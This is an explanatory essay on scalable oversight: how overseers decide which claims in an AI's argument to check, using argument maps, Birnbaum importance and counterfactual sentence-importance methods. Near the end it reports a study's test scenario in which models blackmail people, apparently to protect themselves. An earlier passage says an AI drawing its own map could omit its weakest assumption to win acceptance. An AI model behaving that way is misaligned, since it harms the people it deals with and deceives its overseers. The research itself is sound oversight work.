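# Choosing which claims in an AI-generated argument people should check

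## Why people cannot check every step of an AI's argument

AI systems now write long arguments that people have to act on, such as research papers, mathematical proofs, explanations of why a code change is safe, and memos recommending a purchase. The *overseer* is the person or team who must decide whether to accept the conclusion. An overseer may have a few hours to check an argument with hundreds of steps, and the harm from accepting a false conclusion can far exceed what the AI's work cost. The overseer usually can't check every step, so they have to choose which ones to check.

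A *claim* is one statement in an argument that can be true or false. An *inference* is the step from some claims to another, and it is itself a claim that the first ones support the second. Inferences need checking as much as facts do, because a memo can have the correct price, size and lifetime for two pumps and still have the wrong conclusion about which one to buy. The *checking budget* is the human time available for verifying one argument.

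Research on this problem is mostly called *scalable oversight*, which means supervising systems whose work the supervisor could not reproduce. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform people on most of the skills a task requires. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it as research into techniques that may let less capable systems oversee and control more capable ones.

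An overseer may fail to check a step because nobody on the team can follow it, or because following it would take three days and the team has only an afternoon. A specialist with enough time could often work out whether any single step holds, but nobody will pay for that on every step.

The usual experiment in this field, called sandwiching, can reproduce either a lack of knowledge or a lack of time. Researchers pick a task on which a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get reliable answers out of the model without expert help, and the experts grade the result at the end. Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version on two tasks, with answer keys in place of the experts. In one, participants answered specialised exam questions without having the knowledge they required. In the other, participants had five minutes to answer questions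 about a 5,000-word story that takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, so they could have understood the whole story but didn't have time to read it.

### More output than checkers

The shortage of reviewers is easiest to see at conferences, where submissions and reviewers are already counted. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 papers submitted for its 2027 edition. Its programme committee wrote in *Explaining the New Policies* that the 2025 and 2026 editions received about 800 each, and that it expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. The committee has 99 members, so each would have about 17 papers to read even if only one member read each paper.

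The committee says it received so many submissions because AI tools let authors produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. It therefore capped submissions at five per author and now asks for a video of an author explaining the work. The number of submissions alone doesn't show how many an AI wrote, but the reviewers' workload is the same either way.

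When AI gives a company more work to review, people can end up checking a smaller share of it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes a software firm whose chief technology officer had asked engineers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer doubled. The share of changes that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote at least one comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review replaced much of the lost human review.

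The share of changes that engineers later reversed did not rise, which is some evidence that checking less did little harm to the firm's code. But He and colleagues warn that reversals miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain. They leave open how an organisation should allocate scarce human attention across AI output.

In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) found a similar decline in open-source AI projects, where the number of human review comments per thousand lines of code fell by roughly half between early 2024 and mid-2026. People were also submitting much more code, so the drop does not necessarily mean reviewers became careless, but each line got less discussion. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the volume of AI output will overwhelm human oversight long before the output becomes too hard for experts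 to understand. They know of no literature on how *human* oversight could keep pace when AI systems produce code and experiments in bulk.

That remark seems fair as a description of tested practice for research teams, but it goes a little too far as a claim about theory. Statisticians have studied how many items to inspect from a large batch since at least the 1940s, and several papers from 2026 apply the same thinking to AI output.

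They propose a comprehension audit, which would use the limited hours available to test whether people understand the work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of research, call in those responsible at short notice and ask them to explain it without an AI supplying the answers. If nobody could explain an important part, the developer would have to pause every release that depends on it until somebody could. The auditors would examine only a sample. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, auditing 17 at random gives a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, but if only one in twenty would fail, reaching the same chance takes 90 audits. No laboratory has piloted the scheme. Passing an audit also wouldn't show that the work is correct, since people can understand an argument without noticing its mistake.

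### Human time against accuracy

Checking an argument thoroughly enough to guarantee complete accuracy would take more time than people have. Oversight instead uses the time they do have to lower the chance of accepting something false, and a better method of oversight lowers that chance more per hour.

*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measures the trade-off between accuracy and human review in a medical task. AI agents read patient records and answered audit questions, such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent also gave its confidence in each answer, and the researchers modelled a rule that sends every answer below a set confidence to a clinician. Two of the agents were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a target of 76%, the first needed human review of 39.2% of its cases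 and the second only 29.6%. An agent's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much human work it creates, which also depends heavily on whether its wrong answers are the ones sent for review.

In this calculation, Chatrath and colleagues assumed, but did not measure, that clinicians' review yields a correct result 90% of the time. Because reviewers also make mistakes under this assumption, no amount of review could raise the combined system's accuracy above 90%.

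Extra hours of review also bring smaller and smaller improvements. In the simulations of *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026), human review improved results quickly at first and then hardly at all, once people had looked at enough of the uncertain cases. A little review was enough when the simulated model had high confidence in most of its answers, but people had to do much more when it had low confidence in many. Each hour of review also takes time from other work. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a code reviewer who has less time for a fragile module after re-checking a reliable one.

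People who can't check every claim carefully can skim many and verify only a few. *Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) models this approach. In the model, the benefit from skimming grows at best with the square root of the number of items skimmed, so for a fixed number of careful checks, skimming four times as many items can double the benefit. However, the model assumes that nobody is trying to fool the reader, which may be wrong when an AI has learned to write persuasively.

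Longer arguments also take more work to check. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026) considers a text that is equally likely to be wholly correct or to contain two false claims. A reviewer who checks claims at random and finds no errors must check 5 claims out of 10, or 40 out of 80, to be at least 80% sure that the text is correct. An AI can add 70 true but unimportant claims to the shorter text in seconds, and the reviewer then has to check eight times as many claims.

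### A memo about a water filter

Suppose an AI writes a memo telling a water company that one of its plants can switch to a cheaper filter. The conclusion holds if P1, P2 and P3 are all true, and P3 holds if either P3a or P3b is true. The probabilities are the overseer's estimates before checking any of the claims.

| Claim | What it states | Probability | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | The filter removes enough lead | 95% | 60 minutes |
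| P2 | Flow never exceeds the filter's rating | 80% | 20 minutes |
| P3 | Supply is secure | 88% | by way of P3a or P3b |
| P3a | The supplier delivers on time | 70% | 10 minutes |
| P3b | Old stock covers a delay | 60% | 30 minutes |

P1, P2 and P3 form a *chain*, an argument in which every claim must be true for the conclusion to stand. The longer a chain is, the less likely it is to hold, even when each claim looks sound. If twenty independent claims are each 95% likely to be true, there is only a 36% chance that all of them are. P3a and P3b are *independent lines of support* for P3, separate reasons that would each be enough on their own, so adding another makes P3 more likely to be true.

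The 88% for P3 follows from this. Supply fails only if the supplier is late and the old stock also runs out, which has a probability of 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. The conclusion then has a probability of

0.95 × 0.80 × 0.88 ≈ 0.67, or 67%.

Multiplying the probabilities in this way assumes that the claims are statistically independent, so that learning whether one is true would not change the odds on another. That assumption can easily be false. If the old stock were sufficient only when the supplier also delivered on time, it would add nothing to the probability of P3, which would fall to 70%, and the probability of the conclusion would fall to 53%.

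Bańka and Chudziak's rule is to accept a conclusion only when the probability that it is sound is at least *L* / (*V* + *L*), where *V* is the gain from accepting a sound conclusion and *L* is the loss from accepting a false one. At a probability of 67%, the company should accept the memo unchecked only if the loss from a mistaken switch would be no more than about twice the saving from a successful one. With lead in drinking water, the loss is surely larger. If it were nine times the saving, the company would need to be 90% sure.

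The overseer has to check something, and all four basic checks take two hours in total. Someone with only half an hour could check P2 and P3a, or P3b alone, but could not finish checking the claim about lead even if they checked nothing else.

The claims also differ in how much the conclusion depends on them. A *load-bearing claim* is one that, if false, would overturn the conclusion or make it much less likely. P1, P2 and P3 are all load-bearing, because the conclusion no longer follows if any of them is false. But if the supplier is unreliable, the plan may still work with old stock.

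Many errors in real arguments do little harm. Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, includes a count of counterexamples found in 656 papers from before August 2026. About 30% of the papers had an error with a simple repair and about 6% had a central claim that needed reworking, so about one in six papers with either kind of error had the more serious one. An overseer who rejected an argument at the first mistake would discard a lot of good work, and devoting the available effort to finding mistakes of any kind would mostly turn up harmless ones.

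### What the overseer needs to know

Before spending the half hour, the overseer of the filter memo needs to know which claims depend on which others. This is harder to see in an AI's prose than in the table, because prose rarely comes with numbered claims. A reader could think that success also requires both on-time delivery and sufficient stock, when either is enough, and put the chance of success at 32% instead of 67%.

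The overseer also needs some idea of where errors are likely. In the table, P3b and P3a have the highest estimated chance of error, and P1 has the lowest. In practice, such estimates may come from the AI's own stated confidence, which was more reliable for some agents than for others in the medical audits. Another approach is debate, in which an opposing AI picks the step to dispute.

Each check also takes time, from ten minutes to an hour in the memo, and how long it takes has little to do with how doubtful the claim is. For some mathematical arguments, a computer can verify the inferences and save people most of that time.

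Finally, a person may lack the knowledge or the material to carry out a check. The estimate of sixty minutes for P1 assumes that the person can read a laboratory report on lead removal and that the report exists. Often the material is missing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, examined 24 systems that carry out research with some autonomy, most of them built on language models. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but only 38% came with the random seeds or execution records that someone would need to reproduce a run.

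## Mapping which claims support which

An *argument map* is a diagram of claims, with lines showing which claims support or oppose others. With a map of the filter memo, an overseer can see that the plan fails if the flow claim is false but may still work if the supplier is late. Teachers have drawn such diagrams since the nineteenth century. Van Gelder (2015), in *Using Argument Mapping to Improve Critical Thinking Skills*, credits their recent spread to software that handles the tedious redrawing.

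### From prose to a map

Mapping starts with the conclusion, which can be hard to find. In *Argument Maps Improve Critical Thinking*, Twardy (2004) describes giving university students a two-sentence newspaper letter mocking the idea that Shakespeare was Italian. The students disagreed about the argument and even about what its conclusion was.

The mapper then splits the prose into claims that can each be true or false on their own. A sentence such as "deliveries are reliable and we have stock in any case" contains two claims, and a paragraph of background may contain none. In *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026) have a language model do this in stages. The model picks out the parts of a text that belong to the argument, merges repetitions and rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone. It then looks for claims that bear directly on the conclusion,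 then for claims that bear on those, and so on. The system doesn't allow loops, because a claim can't count as support for itself.

The mapper has to decide whether the premises in each group support the conclusion only together or separately. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan and colleagues, 2018) gives a usable rule. Premises belong to a single reason if each must be plausible before any of them supports the conclusion, and to separate reasons if each supports it alone. In the filter memo, P1 (lead removal), P2 (flow) and P3 (supply) form a single reason. P3a (the supplier) and P3b (the old stock) are separate reasons for P3.

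Next come the assumptions that the author left unstated. Logicians call an argument with a missing premise an *enthymeme*. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) gives a formal test: an argument with stated premises *P* and conclusion *c* is incomplete whenever

*P* ⊬ *c*,

which means that *c* does not follow logically from *P*. The mapper then adds missing facts, and missing rules of the form "if this, then that", until it does follow.

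Twardy's students used a simpler test called the Rabbit Rule, which is that nobody can conclude something about rabbits without talking about rabbits. Every meaningful term in a conclusion must therefore appear in each reason for it. Suppose the memo supports P1 with a laboratory report. The report is about a filter in a laboratory, but P1 is about a filter at the plant, so the argument also needs the premise that the filter works as well at the plant as in the laboratory.

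Objections come last, and they can attack either a claim or an inference. Pirozelli and colleagues give the example of arguing that it must have rained because the lawn is wet. Someone could deny the premise by replying that the lawn is dry, or accept it but remove the reason to infer rain by replying that the sprinkler ran overnight. The second kind of objection is called an *undercutter*. In the filter memo, an undercutter might be that the laboratory ran its test at half the plant's flow.

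With one objection of each kind, the whole memo looks like this:

- The plant can switch to the cheaper filter. This needs all of P1, P2 and P3.
  - P1: The filter removes enough lead. This needs both of the following.
    - The filter removed enough lead in the laboratory.
    - *Unstated:* The filter works as well at the plant as in the laboratory.
    - *Objection to the inference:* The laboratory ran its test at half the plant's flow.
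  - P2: Flow never exceeds the filter's rating.
    - *Objection to the claim:* Flow exceeds the rating during heatwaves.
  - P3: Supply is secure. This needs only one of the following.
    - P3a: The supplier delivers on time.
    - P3b: Old stock covers a delay.

Twardy estimates that carefully mapping a two-paragraph argument takes 30 minutes or more, and he needed over an hour for an argument by David Hume that he already knew well. An overseer with half an hour for the filter memo could spend all of it on the map and have none left to check claims. The overseer may therefore want an AI to draw the map.

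### When joint premises look like separate reasons

The most common error Twardy saw was drawing premises as separate reasons when they support the conclusion only together. Students would put "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal" under separate arrows, each pointing to "Socrates is mortal". This implies that if one premise fails, the other still supports the conclusion, but neither does so alone. Even very bright students made this mistake surprisingly often, although they made it less as the course went on. Cullen and colleagues also list it as a common error among their students at Princeton, along with the reverse error.

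In the filter memo, this mistake would make a risky plan look almost certain. If P1, P2 and P3 were separate reasons, each enough on its own, the plan would fail only if all three were false. Its probability of success would be

1 − (0.05 × 0.20 × 0.12) ≈ 0.999, or 99.9%,

when the correct figure is 67%. A company that needs to be 90% sure would accept the memo on the faulty map and hold it back on the correct one. The faulty map would also mislead anyone who went on to check the claims. An overseer who discovered that flow does exceed the rating would cross out one reason of three and still approve the switch.

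The reverse error is to treat P3a and P3b as if the plan needed both. That could make the company reject a good filter, but it wouldn't add lead to the water.

Students also drew arrows backwards, because "reason" can mean either evidence or explanation. One of Twardy's classes read about an experiment from 1930 in which about 250 American hotels and restaurants, all but one, served two Chinese guests politely. When the researcher wrote to them later, almost all that replied said they would refuse Chinese guests. The textbook used this result as evidence for a theory that people often act against their stated beliefs. Most students drew the theory as a reason to believe the result. An overseer using that map would check the theory to decide whether to trust the result, even though the theory depends on the result.

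### Evidence from teaching

Most research on argument mapping is about whether a course in it improves students' reasoning. Researchers usually test students before and after the course and divide the average gain by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a gain of 0.7 standard deviations would move an average student to about the 76th percentile of the class's scores before the course.

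Van Gelder developed a mapping course at the University of Melbourne, including its software and materials. He also taught it, and his students gained about 0.8 standard deviations on average. His own enthusiasm might have explained the result, so the university replaced him with Twardy, an inexperienced lecturer from outside who had been sceptical of the method. Twardy's class of about 135 students gained 0.72 standard deviations.

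Van Gelder later pooled 26 studies of one-semester mapping courses and found an average gain of about 0.7, or 0.85 in the 15 most intensive courses. For comparison, he cites a gain of 0.11 from an ordinary semester at university, and an effect of 0.34 for critical-thinking teaching in general, from Abrami and colleagues' meta-analysis of 117 studies. Mapping courses seem to be about twice as effective as critical-thinking teaching in general, but these figures come from different students, tests and teachers. Van Gelder acknowledges that nobody had run a large randomised trial.

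Over several years, Cullen and colleagues compared 105 Princeton students who took a seminar on mapping arguments from philosophy papers with 56 students who did not. Between the start and the end, the seminar students' scores on logical-reasoning questions from the American law-school entrance test rose by 2.6 questions and the other students' scores by about 0.5, a difference of 0.71 standard deviations. However, students were not assigned at random, and the comparison group had no special training in analysing arguments. The seminar students also practised for at least ten hours a week and got detailed feedback, so the study can't separate the effect of the maps from the effect of the practice.

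A smaller trial in Galway compared argument mapping with writing hierarchical outlines. *The promotion of critical thinking skills through argument mapping* (2011) reports on 81 psychology students who spent eight weeks learning one of the two methods or in a control group. Both trained groups beat the control group on some skills and did not differ significantly from each other. With fewer than thirty students per group on average, the trial could have missed a modest advantage for either method. But outlines also show which points fall under which, so the benefit may come from working out an argument's structure, however it is laid out.

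The tests have drawn criticism. Van Gelder and Twardy measured gains with the California Critical Thinking Skills Test. Cullen and colleagues consider that test unreliable. They cite studies in which students took both it and the law-school questions, and the effects on the law-school questions were a third as large. Van der Brugge (2018), in *The Use of Argument Mapping in Improving Critical Thinking*, concludes that most purpose-built tests of critical thinking do not meet the usual measurement standards. She still judges the case for mapping to be the clearest of any teaching method, probably because mapping gives teachers and students something to work on together.

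Most studies in the wider literature are small. *Charting the field* (2025), a review of 45 studies of argument diagrams in higher education, found that 34 were quasi-experiments and 26 had fewer than fifty participants. In *The Effectiveness of Instruction in Critical Thinking*, Hitchcock (2017) reports the largest gains mainly in courses built around computer-assisted mapping, but he also cites two meta-analyses suggesting that specially trained instructors who teach critical thinking within another subject may do better still.

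A lot of guided practice in taking arguments apart probably improves reasoning, and maps are probably a good way to practise. An organisation that reviews AI output every week might well train its staff this way. But most of these studies tested what students had learned from making maps. They did not test how many errors people catch when given a finished map of somebody else's argument, which is closer to the overseer's situation.

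### Maps of an AI's reasoning

*Graphionale* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment much closer to that situation. The researchers recruited people online and randomly assigned them to verbal or visual puzzles, and to see an AI's reasoning either as text or as an interactive map with the same content. The results cover the 204 participants who passed the attention checks. The verbal puzzles included working out the order of seven objects, and the visual ones involved completing a pattern of shapes. For each of 15 questions, participants gave an initial answer, looked at the AI's reasoning and then gave a final answer. On five questions, the AI argued for a wrong answer.

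On verbal puzzles, the map helped people notice when the AI was wrong. They followed its incorrect reasoning 14 percentage points less often than people who read the text, and they replaced its wrong answer with the right one 13 points more often. All of this benefit came from the hard questions, where the differences were 20 and 18 points. Across all the hard verbal questions, including those the AI got right, people with maps correctly accepted or rejected its answer about 6 points more often, a difference that could be due to chance.

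On visual puzzles, people with maps were 16.5 percentage points less likely to decide correctly whether to accept the AI's answer. They rejected correct reasoning 19 points more often and corrected the AI's errors 23 points less often. Wang and colleagues think the maps did harm because checking a visual puzzle means looking at the picture, while maps turn the picture into statements. They examined maps that accompanied correct answers and found that about 8% contained claims about visual details that nobody could reliably confirm from the image.

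People preferred the format that helped them less. On verbal puzzles, they found the map more demanding and less satisfying than the text. On visual puzzles, they found the map more engaging and helpful, and spent about 28 seconds on a question instead of 37. An organisation that chose review tools based on what reviewers liked would therefore have chosen the less helpful format for both kinds of puzzle.

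The map reduced misplaced trust more among participants who said they enjoy effortful thinking, but it also made them more likely to reject reasoning that was correct. The verbal puzzles were self-contained, too, so participants had everything they needed to check each step. A map of the filter memo can show that the plan depends on the lead claim, but someone still has to read the laboratory report. (A later section covers how people respond to AI explanations more generally.)

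### Checking a map that an AI drew

AI reasoning can run to more than a hundred steps, including corrections and changes of direction. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built a tool that turns this reasoning into a tree of premises and conclusions. The tool searches the web for evidence on factual claims and translates inferences into logic so that another program can check whether each conclusion follows.

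One example is the question of how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The AI gives the launch year as 1992 and subtracts it from 2025. The subtraction is correct, but the telescope was launched in 1990, so the answer is wrong. A reader who checked only the inferences would miss the error. With the map, a reader can trace the wrong answer to the false date. Sixteen people who tried the tool said in interviews that it helped them find errors and their causes. This is encouraging, but the interviews don't measure how many errors they would have found without it.

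The map can also be wrong. Chen and colleagues took their method for finding premises from earlier work, in which language models identified about 90% of them. If their tool does equally well, the map would be missing about one premise in ten.

Developers often have another language model review the maps. Bąba and Chudziak (2026) tested how well this works in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*. They took 112 short texts with argument maps that people had prepared, and planted one defect at a time. They deleted a required entry, gave two claims the same label, pointed a line at a claim that didn't exist, or made claims support each other in a circle. An AI reviewer caught 96% to 100% of each kind of defect in at least one of three attempts.

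The same reviewer objected to 11 of the 112 correct maps. On 6.2% of the correct maps, it gave different verdicts when it saw the same map again. A program with fixed rules caught every planted defect and raised no false alarms, taking about a thousandth of a second per map. Its score is perfect by design, because Bąba and Chudziak wrote the rules for these defects, but it does mean that neither an AI nor a person needs to look for them.

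Bąba and Chudziak propose first running exact checks, based on fixed rules, on every map. A logic program would then work out whether the main claim survives the objections on the map, and a language model would review whether the map matches the text. If the model was unsure, AI systems would debate the point, and people would decide only the points still unsettled. Bąba and Chudziak have tested the fixed rules and the AI reviewer but have not yet built the logic stage.

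The exact checks also find only the problems that someone has specified. Each map had a space for the type of argument, but the designers had not listed the permitted types. When an AI filled in the maps, 24 of the 112 had an entry that was not a recognised type of argument, and neither the program nor the AI reviewer had a list to check it against.

The planted defects were also much simpler than the mistakes that would matter most to an overseer. If an AI drew P1, P2 and P3 as three separate reasons, the map would have no missing labels, broken lines or circles, so it would pass every exact check. Someone would have to compare the map with the memo and ask whether the plan could go ahead with any one of the three alone.

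### Assumptions missing from the map

A map's most serious weakness is that it can't show an assumption its author left out. An overseer could check every box and line, find them all correct, and still accept a false conclusion.

Wang and colleagues looked at 60 maps that an AI had drawn to support wrong answers. In 30 of them the AI drew a wrong conclusion from valid evidence, and in 26 it included false or invented content. A careful reader could find both kinds of error on the map. But in 10 maps the AI omitted a critical piece of evidence, which a reader could notice only by going back to the question and working out what the map should have included.

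Most of the evidence for a claim can depend on a single unstated assumption. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which people and an AI work on the same map. In one demonstration, a researcher asks whether a redesigned cancer drug helps patients. The system finds sixteen pieces of evidence in favour and four against, but twelve of the sixteen come from studies of mice. Those twelve support the claim about patients only if results in mice carry over to humans, an assumption that none of the six papers in the collection states. In a large trial, a drug of this kind had brought no extra benefit when added to the existing treatment: 27.7% of patients responded to the combination, against 36.0% on the existing treatment alone.

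The twelve reasons to believe in the drug appear separate when the map omits the assumption. Adding it shows that all twelve depend on the same doubtful premise and would fail together if it were false. The filter memo has a similar gap between the laboratory and the plant.

GroundWork labels an assumption of this kind as inferred so that nobody mistakes it for a claim from a source. The AI can suggest changes to the map, but only a person can accept them. These precautions seem sensible, but there is little evidence for them. Vink and colleagues wrote the demonstrations themselves and showed the system to four experts in guided sessions, but didn't measure whether it helped anyone catch errors. They also warn that an explicit argument can still be wrong.

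Another approach is to ask a language model for the missing premises. In *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026), researchers gave a model a premise and a claim and asked for one, two or three steps linking them. They used the same method to produce premises that did not lead to the claim, or that contradicted it. Since a model can write premises that support or contradict a claim on request, a premise's plausibility is poor evidence that it is true. Pirozelli and colleagues found that models also add trivial premises, which someone then has to sort out.

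The Rabbit Rule catches some gaps because it makes people compare the words in a conclusion with the words in its premises. It can't detect a word that changes meaning, such as "nothing" in Twardy's example: nothing is better than a juicy steak, and a crust of bread is better than nothing, so a crust of bread is better than a juicy steak. People also tend to make the missing premise too strong. One of his classes supplied "people see what they expect" for an author who meant only that people interpret unclear evidence in their own favour. An overseer who did this could reject an AI's argument because of a claim the argument never needed.

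Missing assumptions are an even bigger problem when the AI under review draws the map. If the AI overlooked the difference between the laboratory and the plant when it wrote the memo, it will probably overlook that difference again in the diagram. If it is trying to get the memo accepted, it can leave out the weakest assumption. The overseer also loses a chance to find the gap, because people often notice a missing assumption only when they try to connect the claims themselves. One of the four experts who saw GroundWork worried about this, and said they came to understand documents by organising them.

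An overseer with little time could still use the AI's map, but should first list what would have to be true for the conclusion to hold. For the filter, that list would include claims about the plant's own water and flow, even if the memo doesn't mention them. The overseer should ask about anything on the list that is missing from the map before checking the claims the AI included.

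## Measuring how much the conclusion depends on each claim

A map of the filter memo shows that the plan depends on flow and on supply, but not how much it depends on each. There are three easily confused ways to measure this. A claim has *logical necessity* if the conclusion doesn't follow without it. *Birnbaum importance* is the conclusion's probability if the claim is true minus its probability if the claim is false. *Counterfactual importance* is how much an AI's answers change when it writes something else in place of a sentence. The first two describe the argument, while the third describes the AI that wrote it.

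### Logical necessity

To test whether a claim is necessary, the overseer removes it from the map and checks whether the conclusion still follows. The conclusion requires both P1 (lead removal) and P2 (flow), but only one of P3a (the supplier) and P3b (the old stock).

The test needs no probabilities, but it gives only a yes or no for each claim, so it treats P1 and P2 the same even though P2 is four times as likely to be false. Testing claims one at a time can also mislead. Neither P3a nor P3b is necessary by itself, so an overseer who checked only the necessary claims would skip both and not notice if both were false.

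Engineers have the same problem with machines that have backup parts. They list the *minimal path sets*, which are the smallest sets of parts that keep the machine running if every part in the set works. Miziuła and Navarro use these sets in *Birnbaum importance measure for reliability systems with dependent components* to calculate the reliability of a whole system. The memo has two minimal path sets, {P1, P2, P3a} and {P1, P2, P3b}. An overseer who confirms every claim in either set can leave the remaining claim unchecked.

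If a necessary claim is false, the argument fails, but the conclusion might still be true for a reason the memo doesn't give. The figures below are calculated as if the plan fails whenever the argument does.

### Birnbaum importance

Rausand, in *Component Importance*, a set of lecture slides on reliability engineering, explains a measure that Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969 to find out which parts a system depends on most. In an argument, claims take the place of parts:

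importance of a claim = P(conclusion | claim true) − P(conclusion | claim false),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

If flow never exceeds the filter's rating, the conclusion still depends on P1 and P3, so its probability is 0.95 × 0.88 = 0.836. If flow does exceed the rating, its probability is zero. The importance of P2 is therefore 0.836.

If the supplier delivers on time, supply is secure and the conclusion needs only P1 and P2, so its probability is 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76. If the supplier is late, the conclusion also needs the old stock to be sufficient, so its probability falls to 0.76 × 0.60 = 0.456. The importance of P3a is the difference, 0.304.

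| Claim | Necessary? | Conclusion if true | Conclusion if false | Birnbaum importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P2 (flow) | Yes | 83.6% | 0% | 0.836 |
| P1 (lead removal) | Yes | 70.4% | 0% | 0.704 |
| P3a (supplier) | No | 76.0% | 45.6% | 0.304 |
| P3b (old stock) | No | 76.0% | 53.2% | 0.228 |

When claims are independent, a claim's importance is also the probability that it determines the outcome. The supplier claim determines the outcome only when P1 and P2 are true and the old stock is insufficient, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40 = 0.304. This is why the least likely claim in a chain has the highest importance. The other claims will probably be true, so the outcome depends on that one. With independent lines of support, the most likely claim has the highest importance because the others will probably fail.

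A claim's importance does not depend on how likely that claim is to be true. P2 would still score 0.836 if the overseer were 99.9% sure of it, so a high score alone is no reason to spend time on a check. Engineers bring in doubt by multiplying the score by the probability that the part fails. Rausand calls the result the *improvement potential*, which is how much more reliable the system would be if that part were perfect. For the memo, it is 0.167 for P2, 0.091 for each of P3a and P3b, and 0.035 for P1. P1 drops from second place to last because the overseer is already 95% sure of it. (The next section covers value of information, which also takes into account how a check could change the decision.)

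The probabilities in these sums may be little better than guesses. Rausand suggests starting with rough estimates, calculating each part's importance, and then spending most of the available time on getting better data for the parts that score highest. An overseer can also try different estimates to see whether the ranking changes. Raising P3b from 60% to 80% would put it ahead of P3a, but P2 and P1 would still be far ahead of both.

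### When claims share a cause of error

The table assumes that the claims fail independently. Rausand warns that Birnbaum's definition can't be used as it stands when failures have a common cause. Mistakes in an AI's memo can easily share a cause. If the AI misread one spreadsheet, it could get both the delivery dates and the stock level wrong.

Suppose, as before, that the old stock is sufficient only when the supplier also delivers on time, which lowers the conclusion's probability to 53%. P3a then becomes the most important claim in the memo. Its importance rises from 0.304 to 0.76, because the old stock that seemed to be its backup can't make up for a late supplier. The importance of P2 falls from 0.836 to 0.665, because the plan is now more likely to fail even if flow is fine.

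In a chain, shared errors instead raise the conclusion's probability. If P1 were false only when P2 was also false, that probability would be 0.80 × 0.88, or about 70%, and confirming P2 would also confirm P1.

"Importance" also becomes more ambiguous. Miziuła and Navarro show that definitions which agree for independent parts can give different results for dependent ones. When the supply errors overlap, P3b has an importance of 0.57 if the overseer learns whether the stock is sufficient, because finding too little stock also makes a late supplier more likely. Its importance is only 0.228 if someone adds or removes stock, since that gives no information about the supplier. It is zero if the stock becomes slightly more reliable, since that would help only when the supplier was on time anyway. Checking a claim means learning whether it is true, so 0.57 is the relevant figure for an overseer.

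The simplest remedy is to add the shared cause to the map as a claim of its own, such as "the spreadsheet is correct", and calculate its importance too.

### Counterfactual importance

Many AI models write out long reasoning before they answer. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) measured how much each sentence of that reasoning changes the model's final answer.

For a given sentence *S*, they had the model continue its reasoning 100 times from just after *S* and recorded the answers. They then went back to just before *S* and had the model write a new sentence *T* and carry on from there, again 100 times. They kept only the runs in which *T* differed enough in meaning from *S*, as measured by a language model that turns sentences into numbers. The importance of *S* is

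importance(*S*) = D<sub>KL</sub>[ p(*A′* | *T* ≉ *S*) ‖ p(*A*) ],

where *A* is the answer when the model keeps *S*, *A′* is the answer when it writes *T* instead, and ≉ means "differs in meaning from". D<sub>KL</sub> is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D<sub>KL</sub>[*P* ‖ *Q*] = Σ *P*(*a*) log₂( *P*(*a*) / *Q*(*a*) ),

added up over every possible answer *a*. It is zero when the sentence makes no difference, and with logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. Suppose a model answers "19" in 90% of runs with a sentence and 40% without it, and "20" in all other runs. The sentence then scores 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.9) + 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.1), or about 1.08 bits.

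Bogdan and colleagues applied this to ten hard mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They studied one correct and one incorrect solution to each. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, had more influence on the answer than sentences that recalled facts or calculated. Calculation was nonetheless the most common kind of sentence, at about a third of the total. A smaller model showed a similar pattern.

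One problem was to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplied five digits by four bits each to get 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes up only three bits. The model's chance of eventually reaching 19 kept falling until its thirteenth sentence, then rose sharply when it started converting the number to decimal.

An older method interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. By that measure, calculation matters most, and the thirteenth sentence seems unimportant because the model has not yet done the conversion at that point. Forcing an answer measures what the model could say at that moment, while resampling also measures how a sentence affects everything the model writes later.

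Ten problems and two fairly small models are a narrow basis for a general claim about AI reasoning. The scores are also unreliable for sentences that the model nearly always writes in some form, because few of the replacements differ in meaning. The method takes a lot of computation, too. The average solution had 144 sentences, so generating 100 continuations from each sentence takes about 14,400 continuations per solution.

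Models can also bring back an idea after a researcher has removed it. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore kept resampling until the idea stayed out of the rest of the reasoning. They used a test scenario in which models sometimes resort to blackmail, apparently to protect themselves. The models wrote sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", but removing that idea barely changed how often they chose blackmail (its importance was about 0.001 to 0.003). Sentences in which the models planned the blackmail mattered more, although all kinds of sentence had looked about equally important under the original measure.

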